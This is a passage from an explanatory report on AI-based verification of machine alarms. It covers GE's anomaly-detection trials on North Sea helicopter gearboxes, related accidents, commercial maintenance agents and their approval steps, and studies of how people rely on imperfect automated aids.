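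The past data contained unnoticed faults, especially in sensors. A model that learned these as normal would miss similar faults later. GE therefore began with more clusters than it needed and removed those least typical of the fleet. An engineer has to choose roughly what share of the data to treat as suspect, usually 1% or 2%. GE chose 8% for Bristow's fleet because sensor problems were so common.

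Most parts had both absolute and trend models. An absolute model compares a gearbox's vibration with the fleet's. A trend model first subtracts the running median of that gearbox's own history, so it responds to change. A quiet gearbox can vibrate much more than it used to and still be quieter than most, in which case only the trend model would react. GE also modelled two indicators of sudden impulses separately from eight others so that neither group would mask the other. This gave most parts four models, any of which could raise an alert. In the first trial, a model needed three abnormal results out of the last four to raise one.

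For the second trial, GE converted the fitness score to a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1. It simulated extreme recordings from each model and fitted a distribution to their scores, which let it use one threshold, 0.9, for every part. Despite the name, a value of 0.9 means that a recording is very unusual for a healthy fleet, not that the gearbox has a 90% chance of being faulty. A broken cable can produce a value of 1. A plant therefore couldn't use this number in Elkan's cost rule, which requires the probability of a real fault.

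GE also added "influence factors", which show how much each indicator contributed to an alert. These usually helped, but on one input shaft the detector kept raising alerts although no indicator looked abnormal, and the standard influence factors did not single out any indicator. GE's analysts eventually found an unusual relationship between two indicators that were each normal on their own. They never learned what caused it and decided that no action was needed.

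### Forty flying hours of warning

GE first tested the detector on stored data from the cracked pinion. Several indicators had risen before mechanics removed the gearbox, but such trends are common and most of the values were ordinary for the fleet. One measure of gear vibration was high, but it had also been high before the crack developed. HUMS, which checked each indicator separately, understandably raised no alert.

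The combination was much more unusual. The trend model's score became clearly abnormal about 40 flying hours before the gearbox was removed, and the absolute model's score also crossed its threshold before then. After GE rebuilt the models, both gave about 40 hours' warning. In the first trial, each aircraft averaged about 3.6 flying hours a day, so 40 hours would be about 11 days. That is enough time if somebody checks the alerts every day and acts on them, but it leaves little time to wait and see, which suits a slowly failing bearing in a paper mill.

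This is the programme's best evidence that the detector could find a dangerous gear fault, and it proves that the existing sensors had recorded a usable warning. But it comes from a single crack, which prompted the research, so the developers knew about it from the start. We can't use it to estimate what share of other cracks the detector would find.

### Two periods over the North Sea

The first trial ran from May to November 2006. Every night, the day's HUMS data went automatically from Aberdeen to a GE server in Southampton. Bristow's HUMS engineer logged in on most days to examine new alerts. For each one, the engineer looked for the indicators responsible, checked the raw signals for sensor faults and searched the maintenance records for recent work. If something seemed wrong with the aircraft, Bristow raised a maintenance task.

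The transfers were reliable, although they depended on the engineer's own computer being switched on. The main difficulty was the time it took to investigate alerts. The detector raised about eight a day, and HUMS raised nearly as many.

For the second trial, which began in January 2008, GE's analysts therefore looked at the alerts first and sent Bristow a daily report on those worth following up. They also had access to Bristow's maintenance records. The formal trial lasted six months, but the system stayed in use until December, and the statistics cover almost the whole year.

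| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates covered** | 1 June to 30 November 2006 | 7 January to 19 December 2008 |
| **Flying hours** | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| **First person to review an anomaly alert** | Bristow's engineer | GE's analysts |
| **Alert threshold** | Different for each model | 0.9 for all models |
| **HUMS alerts** | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| **Anomaly alerts** | 1,484 | 1,509 |
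| **HUMS alerts per 100 flying hours** | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| **Anomaly alerts per 100 flying hours** | 14.9 | 13.6 |

The detector's alert rate fell by about 9% between the periods, and in 2008 it was 14% lower than the HUMS rate. Neither figure is very informative. We can't tell what caused the fall, because GE had rebuilt the models, changed the threshold and added new models for important shafts, and several aircraft had left the fleet. The HUMS rate for 2008 is based on raw alerts, including some that an optional new filter would have hidden from the operator.

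Alert counts are also misleading because the two systems' alerts lasted for different lengths of time. In the first period, most HUMS alerts lasted one day, because engineers normally reset the thresholds after investigating. The detector kept comparing each gearbox with the fleet, so some of its alerts lasted for months. This can be an advantage, because if a gearbox or sensor is already faulty when HUMS sets its thresholds, HUMS may treat the fault as normal.

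A few faults can also dominate the statistics. In the first period, 42% of all abnormal readings came from one of the 11 sensor positions, and two aircraft accounted for 81% of those. GE attributed the trouble on both aircraft to wiring, so about a third of the detector's abnormal readings probably came from two wiring faults.

### Thirty cases, four with visible damage

The CAA doesn't divide the 2,993 anomaly alerts into real defects, sensor faults and unexplained alerts. Even the HUMS totals combine sensor alerts with defect alerts. The only information on causes comes from 15 example cases for each trial, some of them from shortly before the first trial or from the year between the two. Sorting them by what the follow-up established gives this picture:

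| Result of the follow-up | First 15 cases | Second 15 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics saw damage or wear on the aircraft | 2 | 2 |
| Engineers suspected an aircraft fault, but nobody confirmed damage | 2 | 6 |
| Sensor, wiring or recording-unit fault | 7 | 2 |
| False or premature alert | 2 | 1 |
| Unexplained | 2 | 4 |

GE and Bristow chose the first 15 cases together, trying to reflect the overall experience of the trial. But one case can include hundreds of abnormal readings, so these proportions don't apply to the alerts.

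The four cases with visible damage or wear were a cooling fan that had rubbed against its casing, damaged hinge bearings in a tail rotor, worn link bearings in another tail rotor, and a worn bearing mount near an engine input shaft. HUMS had raised alerts in all four cases and the detector in three.

The detector came closest to an independent discovery on a gearbox that drives hydraulic and electrical equipment, where it raised alerts about rising vibration and HUMS did not. Mechanics working on the hydraulic pump found its drive shaft worn. The vibration stopped rising after the repair but stayed high, so GE classed the case as unexplained.

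For the larger gearboxes, there is no evidence of what was found after removal. In one case, three sensors recorded rising vibration from a gear in the main gearbox, and the detector raised alerts for months while HUMS raised none. Mechanics then rejected the gearbox because of metal in the oil. Nobody identified where the metal came from, so the case can't be confirmed as a success for the detector. Bristow asked the manufacturer, Eurocopter, for a strip report, which records what a workshop finds when it takes a gearbox apart, but received no reply. It obtained no strip reports on rejected components in either trial.

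GE had to use a weaker standard. It counted an indication as correct if the operator decided that maintenance was necessary and the data returned to normal afterwards. This shows that the work removed whatever was causing the abnormal data, but not which part was faulty. On one aircraft, abnormal readings disappeared when mechanics replaced a main gearbox that had reached the end of its service life. They had apparently fitted a new wiring harness too, and GE concluded that the old wiring had been the problem. If engineers had rejected that gearbox because of the alerts, the same data would have counted as a correctly detected gearbox fault.

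Sensor faults were easier to confirm. In 2006, the detector raised many alerts on one aircraft after mechanics installed a particular recording unit. When they moved the unit to a second aircraft and then back, the alerts moved with it. HUMS had raised no alert about the unit. Moving the suspect part is a much better test than waiting for data to return to normal, because it changes one thing at a time. A plant could do the same with sensors and cables to get good ground truth for one common class of alarms without opening a machine.

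Even so, one swap may not be enough. On another aircraft, exchanging two sensors had no effect, but a later exchange with a third sensor brought the readings back to normal. GE didn't know exactly what mechanics had done the first time, such as whether they had also changed the insulating washer, and thought such details might explain the difference.

### If the detector had been allowed to dismiss alerts

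The cases where only HUMS raised an alert give some idea of how the detector would have performed as a verifier. The most important is the tail rotor with damaged hinge bearings. HUMS detected increased vibration at the shaft's speed, and mechanics replaced three bearings. The detector's fitness score responded to the change but never crossed the threshold. If Bristow had let the detector dismiss HUMS alerts, it would have dismissed this one.

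GE had two explanations. The model combined eight indicators, so a large change in one of them had limited effect. Other aircraft had also suffered similar bearing damage after a change of grease, so the training data may have included such damage as normal. The second explanation is worrying for any verifier trained on a plant's own history, because the verifier may learn to classify a common fault as normal.

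GE then built separate models for the important shafts, and these did raise alerts on the stored data from the tail rotor. In the second trial, they also raised alerts on two other tail rotors that needed maintenance. These two alerts are more convincing than the repeat test on the original case, although HUMS had also detected both problems.

In another case, HUMS repeatedly raised alerts about a gearbox on the right-hand side of an aircraft. The gearbox's vibration was rising but was still ordinary for the fleet, and the detector's two main models raised no alerts. The vibration fell again and Bristow stopped its extra monitoring. GE presents this as a false HUMS alert that the detector avoided. But one of the detector's other models did raise alerts on the same gearbox, so a verifier that forwarded an alarm whenever any model raised an alert would have forwarded this one.

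The third case concerns a gearbox that Bristow rejected in 2007 after a brief spike in the data, which the detector did not flag. The readings had returned to normal before the rejection, and GE thought the gearbox might have lasted until the next planned replacement. That is plausible, but without a strip report we don't know whether the gearbox was healthy.

These cases aren't enough to estimate retention. HUMS raised 3,130 alerts over the two periods, and the CAA doesn't report how many the detector would have dismissed. The detector raised an alert in three of the four cases where mechanics saw damage, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%. Even that interval treats the four cases as a random sample, although they were selected.

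GE's experiment with a stricter threshold has the same weakness. After a separate project on military Chinook helicopters, GE calculated what would have happened in 2008 with a threshold of 0.98. The number of alerts would have fallen from 1,509 to 587, and 14 of the 15 example cases would still have triggered an alert. The missed case was probably a real fault, because a cooling fan's high vibration disappeared when mechanics replaced the fan. A sample of 15 is also too small to rule out losing almost a third of such cases.

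### Suppressing repeats

Towards the end of the programme, GE used stored results from the trials to test a method closer to alarm verification, which was meant to stop engineers from having to review the same problem repeatedly. For each alert, the method reduces the eight influence factors to a vector of four numbers. It then measures the angle between this vector and the one from the last alert that an engineer acknowledged, much as MindRAG does with two spectra. A small angle means that much the same indicators are responsible for both alerts. If the angle is small and the fitness score has changed little, the method suppresses the new alert as a repeat. Otherwise, an engineer has to review it.

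This is a promising form of unreviewed dismissal because a person has already examined the original problem. Comparing each alert with the last acknowledged one lets small changes add up until they cross the limit. If the program instead compared each alert with the one just before it, a slowly growing fault could go unnoticed because no single step would be large enough. The method still depends on the engineer's first judgement. If the engineer mistook bearing damage for a cable fault, the program would suppress further alerts until the damage changed noticeably.

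GE also built probabilistic networks to look for ordinary explanations for alerts. One checked whether an alert followed a sudden step in the data, which often indicates recent maintenance. Another looked for four patterns typical of sensor and wiring faults. A separate program rated an anomaly as more significant if it was severe and few other gearboxes had shown anything similar, on the grounds that sensor faults are common and serious gear faults are rare.

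The cracked pinion received a high rating. The tail rotor bearings show that rarity could be a misleading sign of a fault, because the change of grease had caused real damage on several aircraft. A factory could have the same problem after installing a bad batch of bearings. GE demonstrated these programs only on selected cases and recommended developing them further before anyone used them in service.

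### The regulator's verdict

The CAA concluded that the programme had "clearly demonstrated" that the detector was "both effective and practical". GE's report recommended a plan for bringing such systems to helicopters serving the UK's offshore industry, with a controlled introduction to check their performance. The industry body Oil & Gas UK decided to adopt the technology, and the manufacturer AgustaWestland licensed GE's system for one of its helicopters.

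The trials are good evidence that the system is "practical". Data arrived nearly every night, engineers could use the website, and GE's analysts reduced Bristow's workload. The trials also support the claim that it is "effective" for sensor faults, several of which HUMS had missed for months. For dangerous gear damage, the evidence comes from the stored data on one cracked pinion. Neither trial produced a confirmed gear or bearing fault inside a main gearbox.

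A longer trial might not have changed this. The two periods total about 21,000 flying hours. If a serious gear crack develops once in 100,000 hours, the chance of seeing at least one during the two periods is about 19%.

The verdict was still reasonable, because the detector could only add alerts. If it missed a fault, HUMS and the chip detector still worked as before. If it raised a false alert, an engineer lost some time, or at worst Bristow removed a good gearbox. One convincing crack and a manageable workload may justify an additional warning, but they wouldn't justify letting the same system silence HUMS warnings, since each mistake could then remove protection the aircraft already had. A plant considering an AI agent should be careful not to use evidence from a system that only adds alerts to justify one that can silence them.

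Known failures can supply some of the evidence that a live trial can't. The CAA's *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012) extends the method to tail rotors and uses data from three accidents and incidents, including a broken rotor blade. It also compares alerts with maintenance records from Bristow's fleet. Before a live trial, a plant could collect recordings from the worst past breakdowns at its own site and at similar plants, and require an agent to pass on the alarms from all of them.

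### Two gearboxes that gave little warning

On 1 April 2009, less than four months after the second trial ended, the main gearbox of Super Puma G-REDL failed over the North Sea, and all 16 people on board died. The helicopter was an AS332L2, a later version of the type in the trials, and belonged to another operator. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in 2011 that a planet gear, one of several that circle a central gear inside the gearbox, had broken from metal fatigue.

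The only indication of the damage was a metal particle that engineers found on a chip detector a week, and 36 flying hours, before the accident. According to the investigators, the actions that followed did not lead anyone to recognise the particle as a sign that the planet gear was deteriorating. After that, none of the existing detection methods, including vibration monitoring, gave any indication of the damage.

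People dismissed a true alarm, and no second alarm came. A slowly failing bearing would have offered more chances to catch the fault. A verifier that looked only at vibration would also have had no good reason to disagree with the dismissal. On a machine with several kinds of monitoring, an agent should therefore never dismiss an oil-system alarm just because the vibration signal is quiet.

On 29 April 2016, the main rotor of an EC225 (LN-OJF), a newer Super Puma model, came off near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. Norway's accident investigation board reported in 2018 that a planet gear had again broken from fatigue. This time, the crack had grown mostly beneath the surface and shed few particles. Neither the chip detectors nor the vibration monitoring had warned of it, and the board considered the aircraft's monitoring systems unlikely to detect a failure that developed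 this way.

HUMS raised no alarm on LN-OJF, so an alarm verifier could not have helped. It is unclear whether GE's detector would have helped. It could combine weak signs from several indicators, as it did for the cracked pinion, but it used the same sensors and indicators as HUMS. Planet gears are particularly hard to monitor because they move around inside the gearbox, so the path their vibration takes to a fixed sensor keeps changing. If a crack leaves no usable trace in the measurements, better analysis can't detect it, and the operator needs a different sensor, earlier replacement of the part or a stronger design.

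## Systems already in use and the analyst's part in them

Several companies now sell or use AI that examines machine alarms, and most say that a person makes the final decision. The main exceptions involve work orders. At one aluminium mill, software creates them before any engineer has looked at the alert. Published examples of software dismissing alarms automatically are much harder to find, though companies would have little reason to advertise this.

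### Facts first, then a language model

Of the systems that use a language model, IBM's Condition Insight Agent is the best documented. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works inside a computerised maintenance management system (CMMS), the software in which a plant keeps its work orders and machine records. The agent reviews a machine's recent history, including any alerts, and rates the machine's condition as "normal", "needs attention" or "not enough data", but it doesn't verify individual alarms.

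Fixed code first turns the records into a packet of facts. For a gauge, such as a thermometer, the code calculates the average and spread of past readings and looks for outliers and sudden jumps. For a running total, such as hours of operation, it calculates the change between readings. A drop in the total means that someone reset the meter, and a long run of readings with no change suggests that the machine stood still.

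The code also links past work orders to the known ways in which that type of machine fails. It represents each work order and each failure mechanism as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then finds the set of links **T** that minimises:

**C**·**T** − *εH*(**T**) + *ρ*₁KL(**T1**, **w**) + *ρ*₂KL(**T**ᵀ**1**, **m**)

**C** contains the squared distances between the work orders **w** and the mechanisms **m**, so the first term favours links between similar meanings. The entropy term *H* lets one work order count towards several plausible mechanisms. The two KL terms penalise unlinked items but allow them, so a note about repainting a pump need not be matched to a bearing failure.

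The language model receives only this packet, which limits both what it can invent and what it can notice. The meters in a CMMS hold occasional readings, often averaged beforehand, so the model would miss a pitted bearing race that shows up only in an envelope spectrum unless another system had already raised an alert. *Predictive Maintenance MCP* (Di Maggio, 2026) demonstrates that language models can also call fixed tools for vibration analysis, but it is a proof of concept and does not test how accurately the system finds faults.

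IBM's model then writes observations and recommendations and chooses one of the three ratings. Its instructions list the criteria for the rating, such as delayed work orders, emergency repairs and unusual meter readings. A separate program applies the same criteria as fixed rules. The system compares the two ratings and revises or suppresses conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. All recommendations are advisory, and none starts an action automatically.

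This check can catch an unsupported claim, but it is much less likely to catch a fault that the records don't show, because the rules and the model depend on the same records.

### What IBM measured

IBM evaluated the system on about 1,500 machines of 16 types at 14 sites. A "substantial portion" was rated "not enough data", which is a sensible answer but leaves the work to the analyst. O'Donncha and colleagues don't give a number for any of the three ratings. They report that users overrode some results, mainly because of local knowledge or planned changes in operation, but don't say how often.

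Practitioners estimated that collecting and comparing the records for one machine takes 20 to 30 minutes. The agent takes 15 to 30 seconds. For 1,500 machines, that is 500 to 750 hours of work compared with 6 to 13 hours of computing. A person still has to check the results, which adds 125 hours if each machine takes five minutes.

The researchers had a second language model check each statement against the packet of facts. It judged 21.4% of statements unsupported when the first model worked from the raw records, and 0.3% when the first model worked from the packet. Some of the improvement may come from the scoring method, because a correct statement based on the raw records could count as unsupported if the packet omitted that detail.

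Adding the rules to the model's instructions raised its agreement with the rule-based rating from 70% to 91%. At 91%, the two ratings would still differ on about 135 of 1,500 machines.

None of these measures compares a rating with the machine's actual condition. If a bearing is failing and both the model and the rules rate the machine as normal, the case counts as agreement. The CMMS records emergency repairs, so the researchers could have checked how many "normal" machines needed one in the following months, but they report no such check.

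That check would be valuable because the agent helps engineers decide which machines to review. A busy engineer may never open a record rated "normal", so the rating can have much the same effect as a dismissal, even though the agent closes nothing. The risk is smaller than with a true dismissal because the original alert remains in the system and, according to O'Donncha and colleagues, plants could previously review only a small fraction of their machines regularly.

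### NVIDIA's auto-dispatch flag

In July 2026, NVIDIA published a design that is closer to alarm verification. Its agent, built on the company's open Nemotron language models, receives one alarm with the sensor readings and machine details. It looks up earlier alarms, the plant's instructions for that type of alarm, and repairs that fixed similar problems. It can then call specialist tools, such as a Fourier transform or an anomaly detector, to determine whether a bearing is failing or the sensor readings are misleading. Finally, it records its observations, the probable cause, a remedy and a recommended action.

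If confidence in the recommendation is high and plant policy permits the action, the recommendation then receives an "auto-dispatch flag". Otherwise, it goes to a technician with the evidence attached. NVIDIA mentions no human approval for flagged actions, and the flag's name suggests that they need none, but the company doesn't specify what the plant's software should do with the flag.

It also does not explain how the agent determines its confidence or where a plant should set the limit. MindRAG reported a sensor problem on a machine that needed a new bearing, and a confidence check would have caught that error only if the agent's confidence had been below the limit.

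NVIDIA also suggests sending the agent batches of alarms in advance, which would leave fewer for people to examine. If some of those alarms never reach a person, the agent is dismissing them without review. A plant would then have to be careful with the agent's memory of past cases, because the agent could treat an earlier wrong dismissal as a precedent.

The company says the agent speeds up evidence gathering, but names no plant that uses it and gives no error rates. It advises readers to start with a synthetic stream of alarms. The design shows what a plant could build today, but provides no evidence about how well it would work.

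### Work orders that skip the analyst

The clearest example of action without review is EagleAPM, software that monitors a cold rolling mill at the aluminium company Novelis using fixed thresholds and machine-learning models. Chirag Agrawal, Novelis's head of data science, describes it in Automation World's *The Insight-to-Action Gap* (2026). He doesn't mention a language model, so EagleAPM isn't an agent in the sense used here.

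A minor alert appears on a dashboard, and the software may also email the reliability engineer. For a serious alert, the software creates a work order and sends it to a maintenance queue without an engineer interpreting the alert first. Plant engineers choose the limits. Agrawal warns against creating a work order for every threshold alarm, because the backlog would grow and people would stop trusting the system.

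A technician still reads the order, with the sensor values and the reason for the alert, before reaching the machine, so a false alert may lead to only a short visit. Novelis records what the technician finds and uses it to retrain the models. These records should provide good evidence about its work orders but little about alerts that never led to one, which is the verification bias described earlier.

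Agrawal reports alert accuracy "above 80%" without defining it. If he means that 80% of the automatic work orders were justified, one in five was needless. Under the cost rule given earlier, that is acceptable if a needless job costs less than five reviews. A quick inspection would probably cost less than that, but replacing a healthy bearing would not.

At Intel, it is less clear whether a person must approve each work order. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) describes software that monitors the water, cooling and other systems in chip factories. It combines several statistical methods into an anomaly score from 0 to 100. A score above 70 prompts an investigation, one above 85 an alert, and one above 95 can create a work order automatically. Elsewhere in the paper, an agent drafts the work order and a person has to approve it. Perhaps the automatic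 orders come from Intel's older prediction software and the approval step applies to the agents it began adding in 2026, but the paper does not make this clear.

Automatic work orders don't require modern AI. As IBM points out, a plant can set its CMMS to generate them. Opinion in the trade press is divided on how far to go, as two articles published by Automation World in November 2026 show. *From Sensor Alert To Work Order* (Veerappan, 2026) promotes turning alerts into work orders automatically, while *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems* (Maldeniya, 2026) recommends human oversight of critical decisions. A plant could follow both if it decided beforehand which decisions were critical.

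### Analysts who work for the supplier

Many plants buy monitoring as a service, and the supplier's analysts may then see an alert before the plant does. The monitoring company Waites makes its analysts' review its main selling point. According to Waites' *Why Human Analysts Make AI Condition Monitoring More Reliable, Not Less*, a certified vibration analyst reviews every alert that its AI raises. The analyst examines the spectrum and waveform, considers the machine's history and sometimes calls the plant, then confirms, reclassifies or dismisses the alert. The customer receives only confirmed alerts, each with a severity and a recommended repair, so nobody at the plant reads the alerts that the analyst dismisses.

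Waites has a good argument for this arrangement. If software learns from the plant staff's dismissals and a technician dismisses a real early defect, the model may learn to ignore that kind of defect at every customer's site. A Waites analyst could cause the same problem, though presumably less often. Waites calls its analysts' feedback "verified truth", which is too strong for an opinion about a spectrum when nobody has opened the machine.

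Augury, another monitoring company, makes a narrower promise in *The Machine Health Platform Manufacturing Leaders Trust*, which describes AI that detects problems and analysts who confirm "critical alerts". This wording would allow less serious alerts to reach customers without review. But Augury also advertises automated diagnostics verified by experienced analysts, without limiting this to critical alerts.

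Augury's newer language-model product, described in *Reliability Agent*, turns an alert into a completed repair log with the next steps filled in. The customer "can approve before anything enters the queue", which could mean that approval is required or only optional. Mohan, Augury's product chief, is clearer in *What the Reliability Engineer's Morning Actually Looks Like*, which calls the agent's output a recommendation, "not a decision", and leaves the final decision to the reliability engineer.

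But Mohan also writes that most sites have no dedicated reliability engineer, so faults go to a maintenance lead, supervisor or planner who already has a full workload. At those sites, the person who approves the recommendation may be unable to read a vibration spectrum. In Machine Design's *A New Agent in Town*, Augury's chief executive said the agents allow plants to do more with "a leaner team", which could leave even fewer people to check the agents.

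Rockwell Automation (2026) announced in July that it would connect Augury's agent to its own maintenance assistant, which helps turn recommendations into work orders. The announcement does not mention an approval step. Rockwell Automation says that teams using another of its products can review and edit generated work orders before sending them to the CMMS.

Other suppliers divide the work differently. Emerson's *Machinery Health Management* offers live dashboards, a weekly alarm review by a certified analyst and diagnostic reports within 24 to 72 hours. A customer may see an alarm days before the analyst does. Weekly reviews suit bearing damage that develops slowly, but if a fault gives 11 days' warning, as the cracked helicopter pinion did, ten of those days could pass before the report arrives.

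SKF sells both analysts' services and automated monitoring. Specialists at its remote diagnostic centre in South Africa analyse customers' data and issue reports and alerts, according to SA Instrumentation & Control. In SKF's (2024) presentation on its services, meetings about feedback and priorities follow the remote diagnosis. SKF also developed an automated system with Amazon Web Services that requires no experience to install, according to Drives & Controls' *Wireless technology ‘re-invents’ predictive maintenance*. A plant could buy it without employing an analyst. Mattalian (2026) reports in *Autonomous Asset Optimization?* that Honeywell is aiming for "autonomous asset optimization", but that goal doesn't show who reads Honeywell's alerts today.

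### Closed alarms and automatic work orders

For a plant considering unreviewed action, the important question is whether the software can close an alarm, or create a work order, that nobody reads:

| System | Can it close an alarm that nobody reads? | Can it create a work order before anyone reads it? |
|---|---|---|
| **IBM's Condition Insight Agent** | No, but people may skip machines rated "normal" | No |
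| **NVIDIA's design** | Possibly, when it screens alarms in batches | Apparently, if the action has the auto-dispatch flag |
| **EagleAPM at Novelis** | Not described; minor alerts go to a dashboard | Yes |
| **Intel's facilities software** | Not described | The paper describes both automatic orders and required approval |
| **Waites** | No, an analyst reviews every alert | Not described; an analyst writes the recommendation |
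| **Augury** | Not described | The customer can approve it first |

Companies have mostly automated work orders, which is a sensible place to start because a crew can discover the errors. But even ten years of successful automatic work orders would give a plant very little evidence about whether the same software could safely dismiss alarms.

### What the published figures can show

Running these systems in service provides useful evidence about workload. A company can record how many alerts its analysts handle, how long each review takes and how quickly customers respond. It can also learn about obvious mistakes, because a technician who opens a machine and finds it healthy will probably complain.

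Acceptance is easy to measure too. Augury reports that maintenance teams address more than 90% of its alerts and respond in under two days, which suggests that customers take the alerts seriously. But the 90% figure counts only alerts that were sent, so it could stay the same even if the software missed half of all faults.

The accuracy claims are much harder to interpret. Waites says its process detects 99.92% of the problems that would cause downtime, which means missing one in 1,250, but it does not say how it measured this. To demonstrate such a low miss rate with 95% confidence, the company would need more than 3,700 independent cases without a miss and would have to know about every relevant breakdown at its customers' plants.

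Augury has advertised "99.9%+" detection accuracy, but one of its brochures gives 99% for detection and 95% for recommended repairs. Neither detection figure comes with a definition. If they refer to the share of faults detected, the first means at most one missed fault in a thousand and the second means ten.

Intel reports a true positive rate above 97% and a false positive rate below 5% for one of its detection methods, without giving the number of faults or the length of the test, which makes the rates hard to interpret. If the software checked each healthy machine once a day and 5% of those checks raised an alert, each machine would have about 18 false alerts a year. Of these companies, only IBM explains how it obtained its quality figures, and those figures measure whether its outputs are supported by the records and agree with the rules.

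Claims about savings depend on estimates of breakdowns that never happened. Waites reports that its work with a packaging mill owned by Domtar prevented 254 events and 1,138 hours of downtime, saving $9.17 million. That comes to about four and a half hours and $36,000 per event, but nobody can observe when each machine would have failed. The mill's unplanned downtime also fell from 10% to roughly 3% over 18 months. This is firmer evidence because a plant can measure its downtime directly, although other improvements may have contributed. They may also have contributed to the 84% reduction Agrawal reports at Novelis, and he gives neither the period nor the method of comparison.

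Waites' most convincing example is a fan at an energy plant. Waites' analysts followed a slow rise in vibration for months and raised the alert to critical when the level jumped. An inspection then found the fan wheel had separated from its mount. The inspection confirmed that alert, but the example doesn't test any dismissals. Waites would probably hear about a dismissed fault if the machine broke down, but might never learn of it if a crew replaced the part during a routine overhaul.

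Customer studies can also miss failures because of who takes part. Forrester's *Total Economic Impact* reports benefits that Augury's customers described in interviews, including technicians' increased confidence in the system. A plant that had cancelled the service after a serious missed fault would be less likely to participate in such a study.

Suppose a supplier has 100 customers, each with ten serious faults a year. It misses 1% of the faults at 90 customers and half at the other ten, so those ten cancel. The supplier finds 94% of all the faults, but a survey of its remaining customers would show 99%.

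## How well analyst confirmation works as a check

An analyst who confirms an agent's verdicts is supposed to catch its mistakes, so the value of this step depends on how people treat automated advice. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with much simpler aids than language models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two errors they look for. People follow incorrect advice, as when an analyst signs off a wrong dismissal, or they overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it, as when an analyst never opens a machine's data because the agent passed on no alarm.

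### False alarms and the people who receive them

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks to do at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place, and had to press a key when the constantly changing value on a gauge below it left a permitted range. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read so that checking it took effort. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure.

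A quarter of the students had no help. The others heard spoken alerts from an aid that was always right, one that gave many false alarms or one that missed most failures. The researchers told them beforehand which kind of mistake to expect. Each unreliable aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials (60%).

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures that set off an alert** | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
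| **False alarms in 40 trials without a failure** | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| **Average time to report a failure** | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| **Sensitivity (*d′*)** | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well someone tells failures from normal operation. Someone with no bias towards either answer is right about 94% of the time with a *d′* of 3.03 and about 85% of the time with a *d′* of 2.04, so the students whose aid gave false alarms did clearly worse than students with no aid.

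Dixon and colleagues separate compliance, how people respond when the aid raises an alarm, from reliance, how they behave when it is silent. False alarms damaged both. After a true alarm, students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 for those with a perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also kept checking it when the aid was silent, although this aid never missed a failure, so their tracking suffered even in trials with no alarm.

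Misses affected only reliance, meaning how far the students trusted the aid when it gave no alert. The students whose aid missed most failures still responded to its alerts at once, but they watched the gauge so closely that they accepted its silence for only 5% of the failures it missed.

In the false-alarm group, 40 of the aid's 72 alarms were real, a precision of 56%, close to the example agent's 54%. The students rejected 7% of the real alarms. If analysts did the same with the 190 real alarms that the example agent passes on, they would lose about 13 faults, more than the ten the agent lost. But students with a perfect aid also rejected 4% of its alarms, so false alarms probably account for less than half of that loss. And an agent that raises precision from 20% to 54% should make analysts more willing to act on alarms.

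Experiments differ on how much harm false alarms do. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes warnings about nearby aircraft on a cockpit display. Systems that tended to miss conflicts hurt performance, while a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved it. One possible reason is that pilots still learn something from a false warning, since it concerns a real aircraft nearby. Analysts may likewise welcome an early alarm about bearing damage that needs no work yet, but not the tenth alarm from the same loose cable. A plant that wants to predict how its analysts will react should therefore count these two kinds of alarm separately.

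### How reliable an aid must be to help

Wickens and Dixon pooled the results of earlier experiments in a 2007 review, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. They estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time before people do better with it than without it. This fits the results for the 60% aids above. It also fits *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, in which Bartlett and McCarley found that aids that were right 85% and 96% of the time improved people's judgements, but one that was right 60% of the time did not.

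70% would be the wrong pass mark for an alarm verifier, because an agent that dismissed every alarm at the example plant would score 80%. The 70% figure is the point at which an aid starts to be useful to someone who still checks for themselves, and it can't be used to decide when they can stop checking.

Even a good aid helps less than it could. If an analyst and an agent make independent errors, and someone weighs their opinions perfectly, their combined sensitivity is:

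*d′*(together) = √(*d′*(analyst)² + *d′*(agent)²)

An analyst with a *d′* of 2 is right 84% of the time and an agent with a *d′* of 3 is right 93% of the time. Together they could reach 3.6, or 96%, but real teams fall well short of this. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment in which people received a verdict and an estimate of its certainty from an aid with a *d′* of 3. Their performance came close to the predictions of the least efficient models the researchers considered, mainly because they gave the aid too little weight. Pairs of people made much better use of each other's opinions.

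The formula also overestimates how well analyst confirmation works in practice. The analyst and the agent usually look at the same spectra, so a noisy recording that misleads one may well mislead the other. If they always make the same mistakes, the analyst's review won't catch any of the agent's errors.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. So a plant can't assume that adding an analyst to a very good agent makes the verdicts more accurate. It may still want the analyst for other reasons, such as catching rare but expensive errors that don't show up in an average.

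### Agreeing with an aid that is usually right

The students who caught 95% of their aid's misses had ideal conditions for staying alert. They expected misses, the aid missed four failures out of five, and the screen showed them after each trial whether they had been right. An analyst who checks a good agent has none of these conditions. The example plant's agent dismisses about 1,300 alarms a year, of which about 20 are real. The analyst would see roughly five dismissals per working day and a wrong one about every two and a half weeks, and might not learn of the error for months.

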